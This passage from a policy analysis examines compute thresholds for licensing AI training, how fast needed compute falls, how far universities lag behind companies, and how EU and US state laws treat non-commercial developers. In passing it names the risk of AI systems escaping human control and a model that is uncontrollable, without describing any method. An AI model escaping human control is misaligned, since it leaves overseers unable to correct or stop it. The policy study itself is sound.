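The threshold would have to drop to 3 × 10^24 FLOP to cover Kimi K2, but it would then also cover three non-commercial models that used more compute: Apertus 70B and MBZUAI's two largest runs, K2-V2 and K2-Horizon 32B. Apertus 70B and K2-V2 each used twice as much compute as Kimi K2.

### How far behind the non-commercial developers are

Epoch's averages track only the best open-weight model on each day. Companies have made those models, so the averages don't cover universities or non-profits. Fully open models, which come mainly from non-commercial developers, need a separate comparison. Mozilla examined 16 notable open-weight releases and found that none included the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

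MMLU, the multiple-choice exam from the 2023 dispute, allows a rough comparison. The chatbot version of Apertus 70B, released in September 2025, scores 70.2%. Llama 2 scored 68.9% in July 2023, a little over two years earlier. The base model of Olmo 3 32B, released in November 2025, scores 75.2%. Yi-34B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, scored about 76% in November 2023, two years earlier.

MMLU probably exaggerates the gap, because it mostly tests recall of facts, while the Swiss team behind Apertus spread its training over many languages and Ai2 concentrated on reasoning with Olmo. On reasoning, the best version of Olmo 3 comes close to Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which is about seven months older. But Qwen3-32B wasn't the strongest open-weight model even when it appeared, since Alibaba released a much larger one on the same day. So the lag behind the best company models was more than seven months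 in late 2025, and perhaps as long as two years. K2-Horizon is newer and may have shortened it.

Lack of compute doesn't explain all of this. Kimi K2 scores about 88% on MMLU, some 18 points more than Apertus 70B, with half as much training compute. Its mixture-of-experts design gets more out of each FLOP, and Moonshot has many more people working on data and the later stages of training. A licensing threshold based on ability would therefore burden non-commercial developers much less than one based on compute. If an ability threshold were set at the level of today's best open-weight models, universities would probably take a year or two to reach it.

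### How fast the necessary compute falls

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) produced the best-known estimate of how quickly better algorithms reduce the compute that language models need. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, they fitted a statistical model to results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. This means the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.8 each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

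Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (2026) reports that Kimi K3's "scaling efficiency" is about 2.5 times that of Kimi K2, which Moonshot had released a year earlier. The figure is Moonshot's own measurement and has no error range. It almost exactly matches the nine-month doubling in the research on compute thresholds, which works out to about 2.5 times a year, though the match may be a coincidence.

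Comparing individual models gives much less stable results. On Epoch AI's figures, DeepSeek-V3 beat the original GPT-4 by seven points, 21 months later, with less than a sixth of the compute. That implies that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell at least 2.8-fold a year. But Kimi K2.5 overtook Grok 4 in under seven months with 1/86 of the compute, a much faster gain than better algorithms are generally thought to produce. xAI probably used its compute inefficiently, and a follower can copy methods that the leaders had to discover.

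Researchers also disagree about whether small developers get the same benefit as large ones. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain that the Ho study implies for 2012 to 2023. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period. These experiments, together with estimates from other papers, accounted for a gain of less than 100-fold.

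Most of the missing improvement depended on scale. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, is only modestly better than the older LSTM design in small training runs, but its advantage grows with the size of the run. Once Gundlach and colleagues accounted for this, they could explain a 6,930-fold gain for runs at the frontier.

If these experimental results are right, the headline rates overstate how quickly a university with a small cluster can catch up, since it gets only part of the gain. Non-commercial developers with runs above 10^24 FLOP are better placed, because their runs are large enough to get much of the transformer's advantage. But the shift to transformers happened only once, and the experiments found little dependence on scale for many of the other innovations, so progress over the next ten years may depend less on scale than it did over the last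 ten.

### Distillation

A follower can also learn directly from the leader's model through distillation. The follower sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar text. The answers are most valuable when they include the reasoning that led to them, because the follower can then skip the long and expensive trial and error that the leader may have needed to find that way of reasoning.

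Distillation adds little to a compute total, even under a law that counts the compute used to generate synthetic data. If a model with 100 billion active parameters writes 100 billion tokens of answers, that takes 2 × 10^22 FLOP, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Training a model the size of Kimi K2 on those answers takes about the same amount. Together, they are less than half a percent of 10^25 FLOP. To calculate this, the regulator would also need to know the size of another developer's closed model.

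People disagree about how much of the Chinese companies' progress comes from distillation. Interconnects argues that it isn't the major factor. Z.ai attributes GLM-5.3's gains to more compute and a wider range of practice tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. A company can't copy those tasks, or the software for running them at scale, from another model's answers. Interconnects accepts that Chinese laboratories could extract closed models' reasoning in bulk, using simple methods described in a recent paper. Z.ai's account is plausible, but Z.ai has the most reason to give it, and reinforcement learning and distillation work well together.

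Distillation can shorten the lag only behind models that the follower can use. When a company keeps its strongest model to itself, other developers can't collect its answers to train on.

### What the tests miss

Epoch AI warns that its estimate of the lag may be too short, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers haven't seen. This is probably because their developers tune them more heavily to public tests. Interconnects notes that Z.ai's share price responds to public rankings, and that many companies, including closed ones, buy training data for whichever tests they are behind on. It still considers GLM-5.3's scores genuine but expects the model to be narrower than its American rivals.

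How close an open model comes to closed ones can depend on the test. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's main index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 (58) and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra (both 53). Agent Arena ranks models on long pieces of real work that people use them for, counting complaints, corrections and failed commands. Kimi K3.1 Pro came first among open-weight models but 13th overall in that ranking, based on more than 17,500 sessions, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site IT Home.

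Other long tasks give similar results. In a small trial, Epoch AI gave six models one attempt each at 11 jobs from its own office, such as designing graphics and writing short research reports. Mantell and Stewart say the open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined jobs, where the closed models did best. In the simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to stick to a long plan.

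All these lags are between public releases, and closed companies often delay releasing finished models. According to Interconnects, this is probably the main reason the Chinese companies seem so close, since Z.ai releases a model within days of finishing it while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. Release dates are the right ones to compare if developers need a licence to release a model. But if they need one to train it, the closed companies would have needed theirs months before those dates, and the open developers' real lag is longer than any figure in the table.

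Some errors understate what open-weight models can do. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of them and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Open-weight models can also improve after release. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 further to make Kimi K3.1 Pro, and within about three months its score on Agent Arena, which measures improvement over the average model, had risen from 0.9% to 5.1%. Anyone else with enough chips could have trained the same weights further.

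## The argument that effective regulation must reach many developers

A commenter on Larsen's 2023 announcement doubted that CAIP could keep its promise to leave the vast majority of AI developers alone, because the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. The commenter argued that a rule with important effects would probably have to reach many developers around the time training more powerful models became dangerous. CAIP should therefore admit, the commenter said, that its plan would probably affect most people working with generative AI within five to ten years.

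The argument has four steps:

1. Some level of ability is dangerous enough that a government should control who builds a model that has it.
2. The training compute needed to reach that level falls every year.
3. More developers can therefore afford to reach it every year.
4. A rule that prevents the harm has to bind all of them.

The commenter then suggested a better threshold, so the comment was more advice about candour and design than opposition to regulation. But anyone who accepts all four steps of the argument must give up either the promise to small developers or the aim of preventing the harm.

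### How fast the threshold would have to fall

Suppose that reaching the dangerous level takes D FLOP with today's methods, and that better algorithms divide the compute needed by g each year. After t years, the threshold has to be no higher than

D ÷ g^t.

The commenter assumed that models become dangerous at 10^27 FLOP of effective compute, measured relative to GPT-4's training methods, and that algorithmic efficiency doubles every year (g = 2). After ten years, efficiency would have risen 1,024-fold, so a training run of about 10^24 FLOP would be enough to produce a dangerous model. At least seven non-commercial developers have already trained models with more compute than that.

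With a threefold gain each year, the same thousandfold fall takes 6.3 years. Threefold is closer to most published estimates, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes three sources whose figures come to between 2.8 and 4. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a worldwide halt to superintelligence development, has published a much higher figure for developers catching up to a level others have already reached. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* puts the likely gain over the next year at about 20-fold, with an 80% range of 2 to 200. At 20-fold a year, the thousandfold fall would take 2.3 years.

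The commenter proposed setting a threshold in FLOP or dollars and lowering it at a steady, conservative rate, for instance by half every year. A university could then look up the threshold for the year in which it planned to train. However, the schedule might not match actual efficiency gains. If efficiency triples each year but the law assumes it doubles, then after five years the threshold is 7.6 times too high, and a developer could train a dangerous model with about an eighth of the compute that requires a licence.

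A threshold in dollars would have to fall even faster, because each dollar also buys more computing every year. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, cite research finding that the performance per dollar of machine learning chips doubled about every two years, or grew 1.4-fold a year. Combined with a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms, that cuts the money needed to train a model of a given capability about 4.2-fold a year. A dollar threshold that only halved each year would be more than 40 times too high after five years.

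### A proposal that accepts the conclusion

The commenter also expected a low threshold because nobody knows what D is. A cautious regulator would start well below its best guess, and so reach many developers sooner than the formula implies.

MIRI reasons this way in a draft treaty to halt the development of superintelligence. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to declare it and get approval in advance, and the treaty's governing body could monitor or pause it. MIRI doesn't think today's frontier models are dangerous in the relevant sense, although they used far more compute than the treaty would allow. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that MIRI set the limits low because the compute needed for superintelligence is unknown, and because it expects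 the treaty to take a year or two to come into force, while algorithms go on improving.

These limits would affect a lot of academic work. At $2 per hour for an Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed, 10^22 FLOP costs about $14,000 and 10^24 about $1.4 million. All 19 released models in the earlier tables of non-commercial developers used more than 10^22 FLOP. If the treaty had been in force, nine of them would have been illegal and the other ten would have needed approval. A laboratory with one of the eight-A100 machines discussed earlier could reach 10^22 FLOP in under four months.

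MIRI would soften the effect by letting people keep using existing models, and it invites exemptions for purposes such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. A university's general-purpose language model fits none of those examples.

MIRI also wants to stop the compute requirement from falling. The treaty would restrict research on better algorithms, and the monitored runs could use only methods that predate the treaty. If that worked, the threshold could stay where it was. But the rules would then also bind researchers who had never trained a large model, so they would affect more people.

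### Whether the dangerous level is fixed

The argument assumes that a model with a given ability will be as dangerous in ten years as it is now, which is more plausible for some harms than for others. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, distinguishes policies with a "frontier target", which concern whichever models are the most advanced at the time, from those with a "fixed-capability target", which concern any model with a given ability. A government that wants to know how fast AI is advancing has a frontier target and can watch the few largest projects. One that wants to stop a novice from making smallpox in a garage has a fixed-capability target, and the number of models that could help the novice will keep growing.

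Toner's analysis leaves out the risk of AI systems escaping human control, which was CAIP's main concern. But in the long run, that risk also seems to arise at a fixed level of capability. Pilz and colleagues point out that even if the leading companies recognised that a model was uncontrollable and declined to deploy it, cheaper training would keep spreading the ability to build one. The argument therefore applies to CAIP's aim at least as well as to terrorism.

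If hospitals and power companies fix the flaws that a certain model could exploit, that model becomes less dangerous, and the authority can let more people train equally capable ones. In terms of the formula, if better defences multiply the dangerous amount of effective compute by d each year, the threshold needs to fall only by a factor of g ÷ d. When defences improve as fast as algorithms, it doesn't need to fall at all. Some threats will be harder to defend against than others, so a single threshold for every kind of harm would have to be based on the defences that improve most slowly.

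Another objection is that a regulator should judge a new model against what people can already download. Larsen used this reasoning for CAIP's test-score threshold, which was just above Llama 2. The objection is strong for non-commercial developers, because their models are well behind the best open-weight models from companies, and blocking one would do little to hinder a terrorist. As long as companies keep publishing better models, a threshold at the level of the best of these would not affect universities.

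But the protection depends on licensing being less than fully effective. If the authority stopped all releases above today's level, the best downloadable model would stay the same while training got cheaper, and university groups would probably catch up with it within a year or two. They would then need a licence to go further. Also, if the models already released are dangerous, refusing to license similar ones achieves little.

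### Falling, fixed and rising thresholds

Whether a licensing authority lowers, keeps or raises its threshold makes a very large difference within a few years. The table compares four rules that all start at 10^26 FLOP. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year and that leading developers' training compute grows fivefold each year. The third column converts the largest training run that needs no licence into today's effective compute. The last column counts the non-commercial developers in the earlier tables that have already released a model above each rule's year-five threshold.

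| Rule | Threshold after five years (FLOP) | Largest unlicensed run, in today's effective compute (FLOP) | Non-commercial developers already above that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to a third each year | 4.1 × 10^23 | 10^26 | 8 |
| Falls by half each year | 3.1 × 10^24 | 7.6 × 10^26 | 3 |
| Stays fixed | 10^26 | 2.4 × 10^28 | none |
| Rises with the leaders, fivefold a year | 3.1 × 10^29 | 7.6 × 10^31 | none |

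Only the fastest-falling threshold keeps the permitted level of ability constant, and it also covers the most universities and non-profits. The slower schedule would exempt five of the eight developers, but it would also let anyone train, without a licence, a model with 7.6 times the effective compute that originally required one.

The rising threshold would keep the authority's workload small, as the forecasts of model counts showed. But it gives up the idea that models become dangerous at a fixed level of effective compute. After five years, a developer could use about 760,000 times the original limit without permission. If a model at the original limit could help someone start a pandemic, allowing this would be disastrous.

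A licensing threshold that includes a cost condition can rise without anyone intending it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests adding such a condition to a compute threshold to protect small developers, as a vetoed California bill did, with the figure set at $100 million. At the prices above, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. If performance per dollar keeps doubling every two years, that cost will fall to $100 million within about a year, and the condition will then exempt larger and larger runs. A legislature that wanted a fixed or falling threshold would also have to lower the dollar figure.

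### The time before others catch up

As a given ability gets cheaper, more developers can reach it, but they don't all reach it at once. Pilz and colleagues explain the order through two effects of improvements in hardware and algorithms. Better hardware lets a developer buy more compute for the same money, and better algorithms improve the performance of a model trained with the same compute. The access effect is that a given performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, so the biggest spenders also move ahead.

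In one example, three developers have different budgets, and at first none of them can build a model with some dangerous ability. As training costs fall, a large company gets there first, then a medium-sized one, and eventually an individual. By then the large company has a much better model. These costs can fall steeply. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

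If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, a developer with 1/R of the leader's compute can match the leader's current model after log R ÷ log g years without using more compute. Apertus 70B used about 1/74 as much compute as Grok 4. If g is 3, the Swiss universities that developed Apertus could match Grok 4 in 3.9 years with another run of the same size. Test scores suggest that the best non-commercial models are less than 3.9 years behind.

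A regulator could use this time to license only the leading developers, have them test their models for dangerous abilities, and prepare everyone else for the spread of those abilities. If the preparations succeed, the followers will never need licences. This is the best reply to the claim that effective regulation must bind many developers, because it keeps the number of licences small even as training gets cheaper.

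Toner calls the interval an "adaptation buffer". Governments could use it to help infrastructure companies improve their security, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and invest in vaccines and disease monitoring. Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by somewhat delaying the release of open equivalents and by improving forecasts of which abilities are coming. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, also recommend adaptation, arguing that controlling which models people build becomes less feasible as developers multiply and also hinders beneficial uses.

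A recent example is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking ability, so that they could secure their software. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026. In October the best open-weight model still scored slightly lower on Epoch AI's hacking index, so the organisations had at least six months before an open-weight model matched it. That is long enough to fix many software flaws, but probably too short to replace the old equipment in a hospital or a power station.

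The strategy fails if defence is much harder than attack. For example, Pilz and colleagues write that even a very good model for predicting protein behaviour may not find a cure for a toxin that somebody designed with a weaker one. The strategy also fails if the leaders don't notice what their models can do, since the buffer starts only when somebody discovers the ability. An advantage in performance shrinks once models get close to the best possible result on a task, although a large company could still run many more copies than an attacker. Toner thinks very fast progress, with several new threats at once, might overwhelm any effort to adapt.

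Some dangerous models may never have been expensive to train. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train. The laboratory with eight A100s could do that in a little over a day. For specialised models like this, there may be no period in which only large companies need a licence. A regulator would have to either choose a threshold that covers ordinary biology departments or rely on other controls, such as screening DNA orders.

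### Fewer parties to bind

The argument does not require a rule that binds every developer capable of training a dangerous model, only those that train one. Most groups that could afford a training run above some threshold will spend their money on something else, and a licensing law would not apply to them. The number of applicants would therefore grow more slowly than the number of capable developers.

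The law could also place duties on cloud companies rather than developers. Pilz and colleagues say that a few of these companies probably own a large share of the world's AI computing power. Governments could require those companies to check who their large customers are, watch for suspicious activity and shut down harmful models. Such a rule would bind perhaps a few dozen firms and would affect developers only if a provider turned them away.

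This would work well on universities but become less useful against everyone else as compute requirements fall. MIRI's treaty would monitor any cluster of more than 16 H100s or their equivalent, and MIRI admits that even clusters of that size are probably not reliably detectable. A 10^24 FLOP training run would take about five years on 16 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed. If the compute needed for the same result fell threefold each year, then after three years a developer could get that result from those chips in ten weeks, and the authority would have to monitor clusters small enough to fit in a single room.

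Another way to keep the number of regulated developers small is to regulate whole companies rather than individual models. Ball and Ramakrishnan, in a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper, compare this with the regulation of banks and insurers, whose products are also risky and change quickly. An authority that supervises a large AI company can examine its security and internal use of models without deciding whether each model crosses a threshold. This approach is sensible if the target is the frontier. If the target is a fixed level of capability, it has the same problem as the rising threshold, because small organisations will in time be able to build what only large ones can build now.

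### The opposite conclusion: licensing can't be enforced

Kapoor and Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, started from much the same facts in 2023 and concluded that governments shouldn't license AI models. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* accepts that a rule would have to reach more people as training got cheaper, but uses this as an argument against licensing. They argue that malicious developers would ignore the law, so governments would have to monitor data centres, and that this surveillance would have to become more draconian as costs fell. Licensing, they argue, would delay the risks by a few years at most.

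Kapoor and Narayanan supported this with two examples. First, the compute needed to train an image classifier to a fixed performance fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year, which is slower than in the CAIP commenter's example. Second, the Abu Dhabi institute had trained its Falcon model on 384 chips in two months, and they thought anyone could repeat this for under $1 million. At the hourly prices they give, $1.44 to $4.10 per chip, it would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million, though bulk buyers pay less. Their estimate is optimistic but about the right size.

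They also argued that licensing would leave a handful of companies in control. If thousands of apps rely on one model, attackers can exploit the same flaw in all of them, and an applicant whom the model rejects for one job may be turned down everywhere. They wanted a varied group of academics, companies and non-profits to build and test advanced models because they thought this would uncover more of the risks. Licensing that heavily burdened universities would therefore reduce safety somewhat, as well as being inconvenient.

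Kapoor and Narayanan's more recent essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, cuts the estimate of the time such controls could gain from a few years to a few months, because open-weight models are now so close behind the frontier. It recommends investment in resilience, such as testing the security of schools, hospitals and power grids. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that this requires many agencies and organisations to act together, which the US government isn't good at. They also think it dangerous to depend on restrictions alone, since a single advance that made training much cheaper could defeat the restrictions before anyone had prepared.

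The case against enforcement is strong when applied to a determined state or a criminal group that already has the weights, but weaker for everyone else. Well-funded Chinese companies are a few months behind the leading developers, and a small group training its own model would be much further behind. Even an imperfect rule might also deter careless developers, who are more common than malicious ones and mostly want to obey the law.

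Universities are the easiest developers to regulate because they announce their projects, publish how much compute they use and train on government-owned machines. So the CAIP commenter and Kapoor and Narayanan could both be right. If so, licensing would bind nearly all the academic developers above the threshold and miss many of the people it was meant to stop. That would be the worst outcome for open research, and legislators couldn't avoid it by choosing a better threshold.

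### Developers abroad

Even a perfectly enforced US licensing rule would not reach developers in other countries. Of the seven non-commercial developers with a model above 10^24 FLOP in the earlier tables, only two, the Allen Institute for AI and Marin, are American. The companies that develop the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese. If the United States required a licence to train or release models at that level, Americans could still download equally capable ones from abroad. To prevent that, Congress would have to require a licence to hold the weights as well.

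A strict national rule could also push AI development abroad. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that developers can use computers remotely, so data centres and cloud companies could relocate to countries with weaker laws. A Swiss or Spanish public supercomputer will not move, which again leaves non-commercial developers more exposed to regulation than companies.

An article in Lawfare raises the concern that licensing could hurt American companies competing with China. It also points out that deployment rules miss some of the most serious future risks, which may come from models companies use internally. Requiring permission for training would address those risks, but it would also cover academic experiments never meant for release.

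International agreement is the obvious answer, and MIRI's treaty is an attempt at one. An agreement would have to include at least China, and add countries as training got cheaper. The CAIP commenter's reasoning about developers also applies to governments. A treaty among two or three states might be enough while only their companies can reach the dangerous level, but dozens of states might have to join later.

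### How long a compute threshold spares small developers

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* predicts that compute thresholds will spare small developers, while the CAIP commenter expected thresholds to cover them. The two views are compatible because they are about different periods. According to the article itself, a given threshold will cover more developers as computing gets cheaper.

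With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the article's view is correct today by a wide margin. If the threshold stays there, the view will remain correct until the largest non-commercial training runs reach that size, which could happen at any time from 2028 to the mid-2030s if past trends continue.

If the authority instead lowers the threshold to keep the permitted ability constant, the period is shorter. Starting from 10^26 operations at the end of 2026, the threshold would fall to the size of the Apertus run in mid-2029 if training efficiency triples each year, or in late 2030 if it doubles. After that, the Swiss universities would need a licence to repeat what they did in 2025. They would need one sooner if their training runs grew.

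The falling threshold would take longer to reach ordinary academic groups. Eight A100s running for a year provide about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. If the same money buys 1.4 times as much computing each year, the threshold would reach a laboratory with that budget in about 2032 with a gain of 3, or 2034 with a gain of 2. The commenter's estimate of five to ten years is about right for these groups if they want to use a year's computing on a single model, but the 2024 survey of academic researchers suggests that few do.

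## What laws in force cover and whom they exempt

The European Union's AI Act already sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and its regulator has added a lower guideline figure of 10^23. California, New York and Illinois all chose 10^26. These laws require developers above the thresholds to publish documents, assess risks and report accidents, but none requires a government to approve a model first, as a licensing rule would.

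The laws are still useful evidence because the next licensing bill could easily copy their definitions. They also show what has been politically possible. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank, finds that the heaviest state proposals failed, while modest ones that resembled companies' existing practice became law. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have put duties on the owners of large computers as well as on developers, so an American computing centre like the Swiss one that hosted Apertus might have had its own obligations.

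### The EU's AI Act

The EU AI Act's rules for "general-purpose" models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to fine developers since August 2026. The Act defines these models as ones that can competently do a wide range of tasks. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The threshold is only a guide, and a model that only transcribes speech falls outside the definition however much compute its training took.

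Eight of the ten non-commercial developers counted earlier have released a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, the EU's lowest threshold, so EU law nominally covers most large academic projects. Their developers have four basic duties: to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data.

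Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's design, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The copyright policy and the data summary are still required.

The Commission reads this exemption narrowly. A licence that forbids commercial use, or allows only research, does not qualify. A university that released a model only to researchers could therefore have more paperwork than a company that released its model to everyone. Meta's Llama licence does not qualify either, because it requires firms with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission.

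The research exemption is broader, but it may not cover publication. The Act does not apply to models developed and used solely for scientific research, or to research and testing before a model goes on the market. A university can therefore train a model of any size and study it privately. It is less clear whether the university can publish the weights and remain exempt. The guidelines treat uploading a model to a public website as one way of putting it on the market, and a model that anyone can download for any purpose is hard to describe as solely for research. However, the Act's definition of supplying a model requires a commercial activity, and its preamble excuses people who develop models for scientific research. A university might win an argument for exemption on those grounds, but its lawyers would probably tell it to comply anyway. The Swiss team behind Apertus did publish a data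 summary.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", though the developer can argue that its model is an exception. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The open-source exemption does not cover these models, so an open developer takes on these duties as well as the two documentation duties it would otherwise be exempt from.

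A developer that stays below 10^25 could still face these duties. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by California's governor, describes other measures the Commission may consider, including the number of parameters, the amount of data, energy use, test scores, and whether at least 10,000 businesses have registered as users. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to a smaller model. In principle the Commission could designate a university's model this way, though it would have little reason to while companies offer stronger ones for download.

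The Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, but only after its release. Unless the Commission intervenes, the developer may keep offering the model.

### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws share their main definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning by the same developer. Anyone who trains or starts to train one is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, has annual gross revenue above $500 million.

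None of the three laws has a cost test. New York's legislature passed one in June 2025, for developers that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed on March 27, 2026, removed the test and brought the law into line with California's.

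Of the three, only California's SB 53 is already in force. Its text, reproduced in the legal archive AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires all frontier developers to publish a short report when they release a model, with contact details, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, and any restrictions. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and protect whistleblowers.

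Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. They choose most of the content, since the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures, according to the California Assembly's analysis. The civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large frontier developers. If a small non-profit trained a model above the threshold and failed to publish its report, the state could not fine it under this provision.

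SB 53 has no exemption for universities, and its $500 million revenue test may not protect many of the large ones. The law counts annual gross revenue without limiting it to sales of AI. If tuition, research grants and hospital fees count, many large universities exceed the threshold. Stanford, which takes in several billion dollars a year, could fall into the same tier as OpenAI after a single training run above 10^26 FLOP, while Ai2, a non-profit that trains much larger models than most universities, would stay in the lower tier.

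The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts "accredited colleges and universities in New York State" to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a computing consortium of the state's universities. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* omits the words "in New York State" when describing the exemption, but on a plain reading those words mean that it covers Columbia but not Stanford. The act does not exempt independent non-profits.

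The RAISE Act applies to a "person", which includes individuals, companies and any other "nongovernmental organization". A state university or a national supercomputing centre could argue that it is a government body and so not a person under the Act. No court has ruled on this, because the Act does not take effect until January 1, 2027.

The RAISE Act also has a provision that looks like a licence. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement lists the developer's name, offices, main owners and three contacts, and the developer must renew it every two years. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

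Under the strict definition this is a disclosure duty, because the Act gives the regulator no power to reject a developer as unsafe. But New York will have an office that receives the filings, a list of the companies covered, and a ban on operating without filing. A later legislature could turn this system into licensing by letting the office reject developers. The office will also publish the names of developers that file, which should give a better count of the largest ones than outsiders can get from test scores.

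Illinois went furthest. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the audits and safety frameworks become compulsory a year later. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law but does not decide whether a model may be released.

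The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same compute and revenue tests as California's and New York's laws, and a filing requirement like New York's. Its definitions and main duties contain no exemption for universities, though "person" again means a nongovernmental one. Under the bill, giving a model to outsiders mainly for research does not count as deploying it, so a university could share a frontier model with colleagues elsewhere without publishing a report. California's and New York's versions of this rule mention only developing and evaluating the model.

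All three laws address very large accidents. Illinois's *Public Act 104-0538* defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. This helps explain why legislators accepted such a high compute threshold.

### Four developers

The table shows how the laws apply to the largest academic run, a fully open non-profit model, and open-weight models from one Chinese and one American company. The American model, Llama 3.1-405B, is older, but Meta published its size and token count, so its compute is easy to calculate.

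| Developer and model | Training compute (FLOP) | EU AI Act | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss universities, Apertus 70B | 6.7 × 10^24 | General-purpose, because above 10^23. The open-source exemption leaves the copyright policy and data summary | Outside all three: below 10^26 |
| Ai2, Olmo 3 32B | 1.1 × 10^24 | Same result, for the same reasons | Outside all three: below 10^26 |
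| Moonshot, Kimi K3 | 10^25 or more | Presumed systemic risk, because above 10^25. No open-source exemption | Outside all three: below 10^26 |
| Meta, Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Same result as Kimi K3, but Meta has until August 2027 to comply because it released the model before the rules applied | Outside all three: below 10^26 |

The EU column assumes that the two non-commercial developers can't use the research exemption. If they can, they have no duties under the Act.

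The compute test alone exempts all four models from the American state laws, regardless of whether the developer is a university or how much it earns. A company like Meta may have trained a larger model since, which would bring it under those laws.

The other provisions would matter if each of the four trained a new model slightly above 10^26 FLOP and released it. In the EU, all four would then be in the systemic-risk group. The states would treat them differently:

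| Developer | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss universities | Covered, with no university exemption. Upper tier if gross revenue exceeds $500 million | University exemption doesn't apply outside New York. May escape as public bodies | No university exemption in the main provisions. May escape as public bodies |
| Ai2 | Lower tier: revenue below $500 million | Lower tier: not a university, revenue below $500 million | Lower tier: revenue below $500 million |
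| Moonshot | Covered. Revenue decides the tier | Covered if the model operates in New York. Revenue decides the tier | Covered. Revenue decides the tier |
| Meta | Upper tier: revenue | Upper tier, and must file a statement | Upper tier, must file a statement, and needs audits from 2028 |

The Swiss universities have the least certain legal position, although they are the developers a legislator is least likely to have in mind. ETH Zurich alone takes in well over $500 million a year. A state attorney general probably wouldn't sue a Swiss university over a missing web page, but the uncertainty would matter more under a licensing law with the same wording, because the university would need to know before starting whether it was allowed to proceed.

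A revenue test for all frontier developers would settle some of these cases. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the state laws use revenue only to identify large frontier developers, whereas a federal discussion draft would exempt any developer with less than $50 million in revenue. That would exempt a small non-profit but not a big university.

### Covering companies instead of models

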